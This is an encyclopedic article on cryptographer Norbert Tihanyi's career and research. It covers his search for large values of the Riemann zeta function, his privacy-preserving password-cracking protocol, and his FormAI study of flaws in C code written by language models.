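# Norbert Tihanyi's career and research, from number theory in Budapest to AI security in Abu Dhabi

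## Training, posts and the move to Abu Dhabi

Norbert Tihanyi is a Hungarian cryptographer and computational number theorist. He studies how to protect and attack secret data, and uses computers to investigate whole numbers, especially primes. He earned his doctorate at Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest. By his own account, he worked as a cryptanalyst, a specialist in breaking ciphers, for a Hungarian state agency, then managed a security team at a consulting firm, and from 2020 held a post in Abu Dhabi. He now works there at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute, and still teaches in Budapest.

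His publications range from large values of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the theory of primes, to a way of testing a password on a computer whose owner is not trusted. Readers outside those fields probably know him for his newer work on security flaws in code written by large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can produce prose and program code. In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) collected 331,000 C programs from nine such models, while one of the earlier studies they cite had looked at 21 programs. They checked the programs with ESBMC, a tool that searches for errors and shows an input that triggers each one it finds. At least 62% of the programs had a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker might be able to exploit.

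The collection, called FormAI, still gets attention. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the checker and its uses, devotes a section to it and concludes from it that the models' mistakes resemble those of human programmers. People close to the checker wrote the survey, so it is weaker evidence of FormAI's standing than interest from outsiders would be.

Most public information about his career before 2023 comes from two short biographies. HITB's *Dr. Norbert Tihanyi*, on the training site of the Hack In The Box security conferences, dates from his first job in Abu Dhabi. Researchr's *Norbert Tihanyi* is a later profile on a website that computer science conferences use for their programmes. Both are in the third person, but speakers and account holders normally supply such texts themselves, so it seems safest to treat both as his own account. They agree on the outline of his career but differ on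 some of the numbers.

### Degrees

Both biographies list a bachelor's degree in security engineering and master's degrees in safety engineering and IT engineering. The later one adds that he earned the IT degree with honours. Neither names the schools or gives the years, so his own word is the only evidence for these three degrees.

Tihanyi's doctorate is much better documented, though its date is not quite settled. His Researchr profile says he earned it from ELTE in 2019. However, the university's list of people who gained doctorates in 2020, *2020-ban doktori fokozatot elnyertek*, includes him under informatics, with a thesis on computing extremely large values of the Riemann-Siegel Z-function, a close relative of the zeta function. He is missing from the alphabetical list for 2019, *2019-ben doktori fokozatot elnyertek*, which goes straight from Tarbay to Torma. The computer science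 bibliography dblp also lists the thesis, *Numerical computing of extremely large values of the Riemann-Siegel Z-function*, under 2020.

The dates may differ because he defended in 2019 and formally received the degree in 2020, but this is a guess, since neither the biography nor the lists give a day or month for either event. The better date for the award is 2020, because ELTE grants the degree.

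According to the later biography, he has also been a member of the public body of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences since 2020. The public body includes both academicians, whom the Academy elects, and a far larger number of researchers with doctorates who apply to join. The biography does not describe him as an academician. A 2020 start is consistent with either date for his doctorate.

Tihanyi was publishing on password security years before he finished his number theory thesis. The Academy's repository, REAL, holds a 2013 article of his that compares two Hungarian password databases (*Items where Author is "Tihanyi, Norbert"*). Two years later, he and three co-authors published an analysis of passwords in cleartext (readable form).

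### The "Hungarian NSA", NATO and Ernst & Young

According to his HITB biography, Tihanyi worked for the "Hungarian NSA" for more than seven years as a cryptanalyst and cyber security engineer. He then spent three years as a senior manager at the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young, where he led a security team. Neither biography gives the Hungarian name of the "Hungarian NSA", so it is unclear which agency the label refers to.

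The later text is harder to interpret because it lists over 15 years of combined experience with the agency, NATO and Ernst & Young, while the earlier figures add up to a little over ten years. NATO does not appear in the earlier text.

If he held these posts one after another and then started in Abu Dhabi in 2020, the earlier biography implies that his agency work began by about 2010, and the later one implies that the whole sequence began by 2005. Work for NATO could account for the difference, or the larger figure could be a loose count of his whole career up to the time of writing, including his first years in Abu Dhabi. The biographies give no start or end dates for any of the three employers, so there is no way to choose between these explanations. The earlier biography's figures are more specific and seem safer to repeat, with "more than" left in.

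The details of his work for the agency, NATO and Ernst & Young, including how long it lasted, all rest on his own account. This is unsurprising for the agency, since security services rarely name their former cryptanalysts. His technical publications are consistent with such a background, but they cannot confirm a particular employer.

The same two texts list his professional certificates, most of which concern penetration testing, the authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Four are from the training company OffSec: OSCP, OSCE, OSEP and OSWP, which covers wireless networks. The OSCP requires candidates to break into a set of machines in a practical exam that lasts about a day. Only the later text lists OSEP, so he presumably earned it between the two. CRTP covers attacks on corporate Windows networks, CEH is a general certificate in ethical hacking, and ECES concerns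 encryption. He also lists a qualification in ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, identified in the earlier biography as lead auditor. These mostly practical qualifications suggest that he did hands-on security work alongside his academic research.

### xen1thLabs, 2020 to 2023

In 2020 Tihanyi joined xen1thLabs, the security testing laboratory of the Abu Dhabi company Digital14. According to his Researchr profile, he worked there until 2023, first as lead researcher and later as head of the Hardware & Cryptography Laboratory. The earlier biography, written while he held the job, lists his title as "Head of Cryptography Laboratory". The laboratory may have taken on hardware later, or the biography may have shortened its name. The dates and job titles all come from Tihanyi himself.

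*Privacy-Preserving Password Cracking* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2023) traces its protocol to a penetration test in 2020, the year Tihanyi started at xen1thLabs. The testers needed outside computing power, but their contract limited what they could share. The paper does not identify the company that ran the test, so a connection with his employer is plausible but unconfirmed.

The same paper shows that Tihanyi kept ties to Hungary after the move. When it came out in June 2023, he had, by his own account, been working in Abu Dhabi for about three years. Its funding note lists support for him from Hungary's Ministry of Innovation and Technology, through the National Research, Development and Innovation Fund. One of his co-authors, Bertalan Borsos, was a researcher at ELTE.

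He also continued to work on number theory. ELTE's *Cyber Security and Cryptography Research Group* (2025) lists among the group's key publications a 2022 article by Borsos, Attila Kovács and Tihanyi on Proth primes, primes of the form k·2ⁿ + 1 with k odd and smaller than 2ⁿ. The article gives upper and lower bounds for the sum of their reciprocals. The page names six senior researchers in the group, including Kovács but not Tihanyi. It also mentions more than ten other senior researchers without naming them, so Tihanyi's absence is only weak evidence that he isn't a member.

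By his own count, his output grew quickly in these years, from more than 30 publications in the earlier biography to more than 50 in the later one. The later biography also lists software engineering and AI security among their subjects for the first time.

### TII and the post in Budapest

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. On its own page, it says it has nine research centres and is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees technology research in the emirate. Recent publications on the page come from robotics, propulsion and space research as well as cryptography. TII also built the Falcon language models. One of them was among the nine models whose code Tihanyi and his colleagues compared in 2024, so he was testing his own employer's product alongside those of its competitors.

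Tihanyi probably works in TII's Cryptography Research Center. When Kelsey Warner profiled the cryptographer Najwa Aaraj for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, in *Meet the Abu Dhabi cryptographer keeping your personal data safe*, Aaraj was overseeing a growing international team. TII's page lists two conference papers under this centre with Tihanyi as first author. The page sorts papers by centre and is not a staff list, so it is good evidence of which centre his work belongs to and slightly weaker evidence of his formal unit. Neither the page nor his papers give his job title, and the papers name only the institute, so "researcher at TII" is about as precise as one can be.

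Tihanyi seems to have joined TII by the summer of 2023. His later biography gives 2023 as the end of his xen1thLabs job, and the profile that contains it lists TII as his affiliation. He registered the account on 31 July 2023, but he could have edited the profile after that. The 2024 paper on AI-written code confirms that he was at TII by then, though not the month he arrived.

Tihanyi kept a connection to Budapest after the move. That 2024 paper lists his affiliations as ELTE first and TII second. His ELTE staff page, *Norbert Tihanyi, PhD*, was still online in August 2026 and listed him as an associate professor, but it doesn't say when he was appointed to that rank.

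The staff page lists three research areas: computational number theory, computer security and cryptography, and the security analysis of language models. He was already working on the first two before he moved to Abu Dhabi, and the third is the subject of his recent work at TII. The page gives the address of the university building but no room or telephone extension for him, which may mean that he is seldom there or just that nobody filled in the fields. It does not show how much he teaches or how he divides his time between the two cities.

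A 2026 conference programme on the website of the computing association USENIX lists TII as Tihanyi's only affiliation, in the entry for a paper by Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues. The university's own staff page is better evidence about a university post, because programmes often print one institution per author even when the author has two. Tihanyi's co-authors on the paper include Richard Dubniczky and Bertalan Borsos, both at ELTE, and the third author, Tamás Bisztray, who is at the University of Oslo.

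Bisztray is Tihanyi's most frequent co-author on these projects. The University of Oslo's *Tamas György Bisztray* (2019) lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in digital security and includes the 2024 journal version of the password protocol among his publications. He was also second author of the large study of AI-written code, which extended the group to Guelma University in Algeria, the University of Manchester and the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil. Ridhi Jain was the only one of Tihanyi's four co-authors on that study who was a colleague at TII.

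## The search for large values of the Riemann zeta function

Tihanyi's main work in number theory, and the subject of his doctoral thesis, is a search for places where the Riemann zeta function is unusually large. For a number s greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all complex numbers s = σ + it except s = 1. The positions of the extended function's zeros encode the distribution of the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, except those at the negative even numbers, lie on the critical line, where σ = 1/2. The conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, was still open when Tihanyi did this work.

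Zeta takes complex values on the critical line, which makes it awkward to search. Researchers therefore work with Z(t), which equals ζ(1/2 + it) multiplied by e^(iθ(t)). The extra factor rotates each value onto the real number line without changing its size, so |Z(t)| equals |ζ(1/2 + it)|.

### Why the peaks occur

The usual way to compute Z(t) is the Riemann–Siegel formula:

Z(t) = 2 · Σ cos(θ(t) − t·ln n) / √n + a small correction

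Here n runs over the whole numbers from 1 up to √(t/2π). Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, and at most heights the positive and negative terms largely cancel. Farmer (2022), in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the typical size of Z(t) below 4.5 even at t = 10³³, near the top of the range computed so far.

A large value needs many terms with the same sign, especially the early ones, which have the largest weights. This happens when t·ln n is close to a multiple of 2π for many values of n, since each corresponding cosine is then close to cos θ(t).

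Arranging this for small primes is enough. Because ln 6 = ln 2 + ln 3, a height that brings t·ln 2 and t·ln 3 close to whole turns also brings t·ln 6 close to one, and the same holds for other products. The errors add up, so larger products end up further from whole turns. Bober and Hiary (2016), in *New computations of the Riemann zeta function on the critical line*, used the same idea with about a hundred primes. They had no rigorous argument for it but found that it works well in practice.

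### RS-Peak

Tihanyi published his search method, RS-Peak, in 2014, in a paper that dblp lists under his name alone. The method relies on an approximation technique he had published a year earlier with Attila Kovács of ELTE. *Improvements on finding large values of the Riemann zeta function* (Kovács and Tihanyi, 2018) describes RS-Peak's three stages: it generates promising heights, discards most of them using a very short sum, then discards more using longer pieces of the full sum.

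The heights have the form t = 2πk/ln 2, where k is a whole number. This makes t·ln 2 exactly k turns, so the terms for 2, 4, 8 and so on line up with the first term. For any other prime p, t·ln p is k·ln p/ln 2 turns. The task is to find a k that brings this number close to an integer for as many primes as possible.

A small case is k = 53, which gives t ≈ 480.4.

| Prime p | 53·ln p/ln 2 | Distance from an integer | Error as an angle |
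|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 0 | 0° |
| 3 | 84.003 | 0.003 | 1° |
| 5 | 123.062 | 0.06 | 22° |
| 7 | 148.790 | 0.21 | 76° |

At this height √(t/2π) is about 8.7, so the sum has eight terms. The terms for 1, 2, 4 and 8 line up exactly, those for 3 and 6 almost exactly, and the one for 5 fairly well. Only the term for 7 contributes little. The common factor cos θ(t) is about −0.999, so it barely reduces the size of the sum. The sum is about −8.1, while perfect alignment of all eight terms would give an absolute value of 8.7. At other values of k, cos θ(t) may be near zero, and the peak then lies slightly to one side of t.

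Trial and error works for a two-digit k, but at heights near 4 × 10³¹, k has 31 digits. The standard tool for such problems is the LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, which can find one suitable k. Kovács and Tihanyi proved that, for any n irrational numbers and any tolerance, there is a fixed set of 2ⁿ steps such that, from every suitable k, at least one step leads to another suitable k. Once a program has this set, it can move from one solution to the next. Their program, MAFRA (Multithreaded Advanced Fast Rational Approximation), produces many solutions much faster than LLL when n is at most about 20. The set doubles in size with each added number, so the advantage can't extend to very many primes.

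MAFRA produces far more candidates than anyone could evaluate in full. The next stage therefore computes F(t), which keeps only the first ⌊ln(t/2π)⌋ terms of the Riemann–Siegel sum and drops the factor 2. For k = 53, that leaves four terms, which add up to −2.78, close to the largest absolute value possible. If F(t) is small, RS-Peak discards the candidate. The last stage adds up the terms between two chosen limits, B₁ and B₂, to remove more weak candidates before the slow calculation of Z(t).

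Kovács and Tihanyi measured how much time this saves, using a server with two 12-core processors. They computed Z(t) with an algorithm that Ghaith Hiary published in 2011, whose running time grows roughly as t^(1/3), compared with t^(1/2) for the plain formula. One value near t = 3.2 × 10²⁸ still took 60,561 seconds (nearly 17 hours). Computing F(t) at the same point took less than a millisecond. The full sum there has about 70 trillion terms, while F(t) has 63.

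The two authors tested the reliability of such a short sum by locating the highest point of F(t) in an interval and comparing Z(t) there with its true maximum in the interval. In three of four examples the two points coincided, and in the fourth the values differed by 0.46%. However, all four heights came from RS-Peak, which discards candidates with a small F(t), so some of this agreement was guaranteed. They also tested peaks that Bober and Hiary had published and found errors below 0.5%, but those peaks also came from lining up early terms. The tests show that F(t) locates peaks of this kind very well, but they can't show how many other large peaks it misses.

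F(t) also seems to be a poor guide to which peak is highest. It was about 13.7 at Bober and Hiary's peak of 16,245 and about 14.8 at a peak of only 12,021. These values of F(t) come from sampling at steps of 1 in t, so they are imprecise. In an earlier example, reducing the step from 1 to 0.01 raised the largest F(t) found from 11.4 to 13.4.

### The record of 2017

The search ran for about four years on the SZTAKI Desktop Grid, a volunteer computing network run by a laboratory of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. Such networks suit the problem because different machines can check different candidates. The team also used ATLAS, a supercomputing cluster at ELTE.

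*Computing Extremely Large Values of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Tihanyi, Kovács and Kovács, 2017) announced the largest value of zeta known up to the end of 2016. The record was about 16,870, judging by Farmer's statement that Bober and Hiary's best value is 3.7% below the largest computed one. The third author, József Kovács, worked at the Academy's Institute for Computer Science and Control, which housed the laboratory responsible for the grid.

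That best value was 16,244.87, at t ≈ 3.9 × 10³¹. Bober and Hiary listed twelve peaks above 10,000, and the next two largest were about 14,056 and 13,559. The Hungarian record was therefore a modest improvement on an exceptional earlier result. The teams were on good terms. The 2017 paper acknowledges Hiary's comments, and the timings a year later relied on his algorithm. Bober and Hiary used LLL to line up many primes at once, while RS-Peak generated many candidates from fewer primes and then filtered them.

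Neither record is likely to be the true maximum in its range. Hiary's *An explicit van der Corput estimate for ζ(1/2+it)* (2015) points out that the value of 16,244.87 came from a thin set of special points, so it is only a lower bound on the maximum up to that height. The same paper proves an upper bound of 8,448,744 at that point, more than 500 times larger. The RS-Peak record is also only a lower bound on the maximum in its range.

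Tihanyi and Attila Kovács called the wider effort the Riemann Zeta Search Project and by 2018 had published thousands of large values on its website. *A computational algorithm for the Hardy function Z(t)* (Lewis and Brereton, 2026) cites a 2019 work by Tihanyi with the same title as the thesis. Its algorithm reduces the growth in work from about t^(1/3) to between t^0.25 and t^0.3 for heights from 10²³ to 10³⁵. These heights cover the range of the records, so the last step of such a search would take less computation.

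### The two motives and the proof of 2026

Besides a general hope of learning about the primes, Kovács and Tihanyi had two reasons to look for peaks. The first was a conjecture that any counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would lie near an unusually large peak. They traced the conjecture to Richard Brent, who computed the first 75 million zeros in 1979 and saw Z(t) rise above 79.6. In such computations, whenever the zeros broke a usually reliable counting pattern called Rosser's rule, there was a large peak nearby. The second was an intuitive argument, which Farmer quotes from Andrew Odlyzko, that a big peak pushes aside the zeros that would normally lie there and might push some off the critical line. A positive local minimum of Z(t), or a negative local maximum, would have revealed zeros off the line.

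This motive looked weak even before anyone had a proof. In 2022, Farmer listed it among mistaken notions, arguing that the peaks computers can reach give a misleading picture of how zeta behaves much higher up.

Their other reason was the Lindelöf hypothesis, which states that |Z(t)| eventually stays below any fixed positive power of t, however small the exponent. Kovács and Tihanyi calculated ln |Z(t)| / ln t, the power to which t must be raised to equal the observed peak. Across millions of large values, this exponent kept falling as t grew. The peaks in their paper give an exponent of about 0.177 for a value of 1,287 near t = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ and about 0.135 for a value of 7,136 near t = 3.2 × 10²⁸. The decline is consistent with the hypothesis, but the hypothesis concerns the very largest values, and a search that misses some of them would make the exponent look smaller than it is. In July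 2026, Lewis and Brereton still quoted 32/205, about 0.156, as the best proven exponent.

Both questions now have answers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independent checkers had accepted it. There is therefore no counterexample, near a peak or elsewhere, and the Lindelöf hypothesis is also true, because the Riemann hypothesis implies it.

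The proof does not change the computed values, because the Riemann–Siegel formula does not assume the hypothesis. The proof removes the two main reasons for collecting them, but they can still help in studying how fast the peaks grow.

### How large the peaks can get

The Lindelöf hypothesis only rules out growth as fast as a power of t, which leaves a wide range. Bober and Hiary give three formulas for the logarithm of the largest values, up to smaller corrections:

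- **Upper bound:** (ln 2)/2 · ln t / ln ln t. This depended on the Riemann hypothesis, so it now holds outright.
- **Conjectured size:** √(½ · ln t · ln ln t), from Farmer, Gonek and Hughes.
- **Lower bound:** (1/√2) · √(ln t · ln ln ln t / ln ln t), which Bondarenko and Seip proved that zeta exceeds at some heights.

For a t with about 434,000 digits, these logarithms are roughly 25,000, 2,600 and 300, so the gaps between the values themselves are enormous.

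The conjecture would allow much larger peaks than anyone has found at heights that computers can reach. Farmer calculates that it suggests values above 300,000 around t = 10³³, nearly twenty times the record. He warns that such values are very rare and may only start to appear at much larger t, so the shortfall is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

Farmer also doubts that the very largest peaks resemble the recorded ones. Each known peak sits in a single wide gap between zeros, where many early terms of the Riemann–Siegel sum reinforce one another. He expects the largest to come from what he calls carrier waves, slow fluctuations in the density of zeros over a longer stretch. His argument draws partly on random matrices, which resemble zeta statistically, but it is not a proof. If he is right, F(t) is a good filter at the heights Tihanyi searched but would be a poor one for the most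 extreme values.

### The reciprocals of Proth primes

Tihanyi and Attila Kovács later studied Proth primes with Bertalan Borsos. A Proth prime is a prime of the form k·2ⁿ + 1, where k is odd and less than 2ⁿ. In their 2022 article, they proved that the sum of the reciprocals of these primes, 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/13 + 1/17 + …, lies between 0.7473924793 and 0.7473924795.

For the lower bound, they added the reciprocals of the first 2.9 billion Proth primes, which go up to about 2.4 × 10²¹. Proth numbers thin out so quickly that the reciprocals of all those beyond this point, prime or not, add up to less than 1/17,179,869,184. Adding this figure to the lower bound gives the upper bound, and the two agree to nine decimal places. The computations needed only a laptop.

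They extended the list of Proth primes to 2⁷² and used it to disprove two conjectures by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun. One states that, for every n above 50, the sum of the first n Proth primes is less than a third of n times the nth Proth prime. It first fails at n = 9,716, and then more than 676 million times within their range.

The 2026 proof also affects this work, which included the remark that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, there is a prime of the form k·2ⁿ + 1 with k up to 2^(n+ε) for a small ε, slightly beyond the Proth limit k < 2ⁿ. Alpöge's proof covers the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the relatives of zeta that govern primes in such sequences. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed this with separate computer checks. The remark therefore now holds unconditionally, but because it allows k to exceed the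 Proth limit, it does not settle whether there are infinitely many Proth primes.

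## A protocol for testing passwords on an untrusted computer

Tihanyi's password protocol grew out of a problem in security work. Well-run systems store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string of fixed length that a hash function computes from the password. Computing a hash is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. To recover a password from its hash, which specialists call cracking the hash, someone has to hash one guess after another until a result matches.

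How long guessing takes depends on how many passwords are possible and how fast the function runs. NTLM, a hash that Windows uses, is very fast. In 2012, a cluster of 25 graphics processors tested 350 billion NTLM guesses a second, according to *ARMOR* (Srinivasan, 2026), a proposal for protecting passwords on small devices. Other functions, such as bcrypt, are slow by design. NTLM also lacks a salt, a random value that many systems put into the function along with the password so that attackers cannot prepare tables of hashes in advance.

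During a penetration test in 2020, a team obtained the NTLM hash of an important service account. The team knew that the organisation gave such accounts random passwords of nine letters and digits, which leaves 62⁹, or about 1.35 × 10¹⁶, possibilities. Some companies sell cracking as a service, but the contract barred the team from revealing any password to outsiders. The team could not share the exact hash either, because an attacker can sometimes log in with an NTLM hash without cracking it.

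In *Privacy-Preserving Password Cracking*, Tihanyi, Bisztray, Borsos and Sebastien Raveau looked for a way to crack a password on a third party's hardware without revealing the hash or the password. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, could do this in principle, but they judged it far too slow. Their protocol, 3PC, instead hides the hash among decoys.

### How the protocol works

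Programs usually write a hash in hexadecimal, with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F. The protocol has four main steps:

1. The client asks how fast the server can compute the hash function in question. It then chooses a set of passwords to try and decides roughly how many candidates it wants back.
2. The client writes a rule that sets a lowest and a highest value for each digit of the hash. The rule "2 to 5, then C to D", for example, covers eight two-digit hashes, including 3C. The client makes sure that its own hash fits. All the others that fit are decoys.
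3. The server hashes every password in the set and returns each one whose hash fits the rule, together with the hash.
4. The client privately looks for its own hash in the list. If the hash is there, the password beside it is the answer. If not, the password was not in the set.

The rule for a 32-digit hash is 64 digits long, however many decoys it covers. The server needs at most 64 comparisons per password, so extra decoys do not slow down the check.

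A good hash function scatters its results evenly. The share of passwords that fit the rule is therefore about the same as the share of all possible hashes that the rule covers, which gives the formula

r ≈ N·|D|/|H|

Here r is the number of candidates, N the number of hashes that fit the rule, |D| the number of passwords tried and |H| the number of possible hashes. For a 128-bit hash, |H| = 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸. To get about 1,000 candidates from 62⁹ passwords, the client needs N ≈ 1,000 × 3.4 × 10³⁸ / (1.35 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵.

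The client cannot always match its target for N exactly, because N is a product of range widths between 1 and 16 and so has no prime factor above 13. To find a suitable product close to the target, Tihanyi and his coauthors suggest LLL, the algorithm that Bober and Hiary used to line up terms of the zeta function.

A small demonstration used the 14.3 million distinct passwords in RockYou, a well-known leaked collection, and a 32-bit checksum in place of a secure hash. A rule covering 5,880 values was expected to produce 19.6 candidates and produced 20, including the right one. Another formula in the 2023 text puts the chance that a password fits the rule at |D|/N. This must be a slip, because it would give a probability of about 2,440 in the same demonstration.

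### The hardware test

The organisation in the penetration test eventually agreed to use an outside cracking service, on condition that the operator's chance of guessing the password was no better than 2⁻²⁹, or one in 537 million. This required a list of more than 537 million candidates.

They ran the search on a RIVYERA cluster of 256 FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure for a particular task. The cluster's cracking software accepted only a coarse version of the rule, in which each pair of digits is either fixed or free to take any value. Freeing one more pair makes the list of candidates 256 times longer. Twelve free pairs would have given about 3 million candidates, too few, so they freed 13 and fixed three. The rule then covered 16²⁶ (about 2 × 10³¹) hashes, and one password in 16.8 million would fit it.

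The cluster tested about 192 billion passwords a second and finished in 19.6 hours, the same time a control search for a single hash took. It returned 806,834,341 candidates, while the formula predicts 806,873,234, a difference well within what chance would produce. Writing the list to disk took less than 50 seconds and produced a file of about 20 GB. A file of all the decoys would have needed about 3 × 10³² bytes.

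The right password was on the list. The paper prints both the password and its hash, so they were presumably stand-ins for real ones. The test is good evidence that the decoys barely reduce speed. Whether they protect the password depends on what the operator knows or can guess.

### What the operator can infer

If the operator knows that the password is in the set, and all passwords in the set are equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-r chance of being the right one. This is the worst case the organisation had in mind, and the protocol meets the condition for a random password.

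Usually the operator would not know that the search had succeeded. In ordinary cracking a match means success, but here about r matches appear whether or not the password has been found. Trying more passwords also adds more decoys. Running the 5,880-value rule against some 194 million variants of French passwords produced 277 new candidates.

Outside information can undo much of this protection. In another of the authors' examples, the client searches all eight-digit PINs and gets nine candidates. An operator who learns that the target is an eight-digit PIN has a one-in-nine chance of guessing it. The authors suggest using more decoys or a wider search.

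They also warn that the choice of passwords to try can reveal too much, since a list built from someone's street and pets may identify that person. The client's name can be just as revealing. In their example, the client is a NATO agency and one of the candidates is "Bices2014". BICES is a NATO intelligence-sharing network, so the operator would notice that candidate at once. The client must also never write a second rule for the same hash, because the operator could then discard every hash that does not fit both rules.

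### Passwords that people choose

A password that a person has chosen may stand out in a list of random ones. Tihanyi and his co-authors ran the candidates from the hardware test through cracklib, a program that flags weak passwords. It accepted 99.93% of them as random and flagged about 571,000, of which 11,763 were based on a dictionary word. An operator who was sure that the target was based on a dictionary word could cut the list from 807 million candidates to those 11,763.

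Some of the random strings, such as "googlefog" and "MRloNDon6", could pass for human choices, but the paper concedes that such a list would not fully protect every human-chosen password.

Elsewhere they make a stronger claim, that ranking the candidates by likelihood does not help the operator, because popular and obscure passwords are equally likely to turn up as decoys. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The decoys are a random sample, while the target is on the list because somebody chose it as a password. If one password was a thousand times more likely than another to be the target before the search, it still is when both appear on the list.

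In the hardware test, a collection of the million most popular nine-character passwords would contribute only about 0.06 decoys on average. If one of these passwords did appear, the operator would have good reason to suspect it was the target, unless there was strong evidence that the target was random.

The paper supports the claim by trying three rules for picking out the same RockYou password. Ranking by frequency and ranking by complexity picked different candidates, and neither picked the right one. But the paper's frequency figures imply that this password occurred only once in RockYou, so a frequency ranking was bound to miss it. A common password would have been a fairer test.

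Their practical advice is better. If a person may have chosen the password, they recommend starting with dictionary words and typical variations, so that the decoys also look like passwords a person chose, and combining this smaller set with a larger N. None of this affects the case that prompted the paper, where the password was known to be random.

### Cheating and deniability

A dishonest operator might do only part of the search and charge for all of it. The client can check by counting the candidates, since half a search should produce about half as many. If the operator pads the list with invented entries, the client can detect this by hashing a random sample of the list.

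This works better when r is larger. The count varies randomly by about √r, so with 807 million candidates the client would detect a server that had skipped 0.1% of the passwords. But with ten expected candidates, it could not distinguish a full search from one that had skipped a third of them.

The authors also claim that the client has plausible deniability. If someone finds that their own hash fits the rule and accuses the client of attacking it, the client can reply that it fits by chance. But in the hardware test the chance of this was one in 16.8 million, so a coincidence would be hard to believe. Raising that chance to one in a hundred would mean accepting about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ candidates, or more than three petabytes at the same size per entry. Strong deniability is therefore realistic only for much smaller searches. If the set of candidates is small enough, the client can let every possible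 hash fit the rule, and the server then returns the whole set without learning anything about the target hash.

### Earlier work and later replies

Tihanyi and his co-authors wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had documented a privacy-preserving way to crack passwords before. *An Oblivious Password Cracking Server* (Calvo, Futoransky and Sarraute, 2013) had tackled the same problem ten years earlier, but the 2023 paper does not cite it. In the 2013 design, the server stores tables of precomputed hash chains. The client reads entries by private information retrieval, a technique that hides from a database's operator which entry someone is reading.

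This gives stronger privacy than 3PC, because the operator never receives a rule or a list of candidates that might contain the password. But Calvo and colleagues tested their prototype on sets of at most 46,656 passwords and said that its expected performance was too low for real use. Precomputed tables are also of little use against salted hashes. The new part of 3PC seems to be the short rule for an enormous set of decoys, which lets the server search at full speed.

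Tihanyi and colleagues published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2024. A year earlier, Håvard Heimli had asked on the developers' mailing list for John the Ripper, a popular cracking program, whether the program could apply such a rule directly (*Implementing compatibility with the 3PC protocol*, 2023). Heimli was writing a master's thesis on the protocol at the University of Oslo, under one of the paper's authors.

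Solar Designer (2023), replying for the John the Ripper project, thought the rule was a poor fit for the program. John the Ripper converts hashes into lookup tables when it loads them, and its comparison code differs between hash types. It could load millions of decoys one by one, but not the 10⁷⁰ mentioned in the paper. Solar Designer did see a possible use when someone has only part of a hash. The rule adds almost no overhead on suitable hardware, but adding it to existing software may take substantial work.

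In the same thread, Matt Weir, whose research on password guessing the paper cites, noted that the paper mentions bcrypt, which uses salts, but gives only unsalted examples. He asked whether every decoy would share one salt (Weir, 2023). It seems that they would have to, because the server needs the target's salt to compute the right hash. But a salt is usually unique to one account, so an operator who later saw the stolen password database could look up the salt and find the target hash, however many decoys surrounded it. This is a serious limit, since slow, salted hashes are the ones for which a client is most likely to need outside hardware.

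The other question was about the paper's claim of "perfect k-anonymity". A data set has k-anonymity if every record in it looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Weir objected that the decoy hashes are all different, and suggested trying to prove differential privacy, a stronger guarantee, but doubted that the protocol achieves it. Under differential privacy, changing one person's data must barely change the probability of anything an observer might see. 3PC as described cannot meet that standard, because the rule always covers the target, so the operator can rule out every hash outside it. "One candidate among r" is a more accurate description of the protection, and it holds only when the candidates are equally plausible.

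Three years later, Srinivasan cited the protocol as a reason to make hashes harder to crack rather than just keep them secret, but did not use it.

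## Measuring and repairing flaws in AI-written code

Tihanyi has studied how often programs written by language models contain errors that a checker can find, and whether a model can repair those errors using the checker's report. The first question led to the FormAI dataset and the second to a repair tool called ESBMC-AI. Both depend on the checker ESBMC, whose lead developer, Lucas Cordeiro of the University of Manchester, co-wrote all the main papers.

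### The FormAI dataset

A model asked repeatedly for a C program tends to return the same few exercises, such as adding two numbers. To get more variety, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, built each prompt from one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, and one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "mathematical", for 20,000 combinations. In every prompt they also asked for creativity, at least 50 lines and a program that compiles, but did not mention security. With some randomness in its answers, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 112,000 programs that compiled, averaging 79 lines each, within 24 hours and for about $200.

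The group then ran ESBMC on them. ESBMC treats a program as a sequence of states, where a state is the current position in the code together with the values of all variables. It builds a formula that can be true only if some execution breaks a rule within k steps:

BMC(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". I(s₁) requires a valid starting state, each T requires one state to lead to the next, and φ is the rule being checked, for example that the program never reads outside an array. A solver searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe an execution that breaks the rule, called a counterexample. If there are none, no execution breaks the rule within k steps, though a longer one might.

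According to *ESBMC*, Cordeiro began work on the checker as a doctoral researcher at the University of Southampton and introduced it in 2009. Tihanyi co-authored the 2024 paper on version 7.4. The FormAI group chose the checker because it solved the most tasks under short time limits in a 2023 competition. But it was their own tool, so FormAI is not an independent test of its verdicts.

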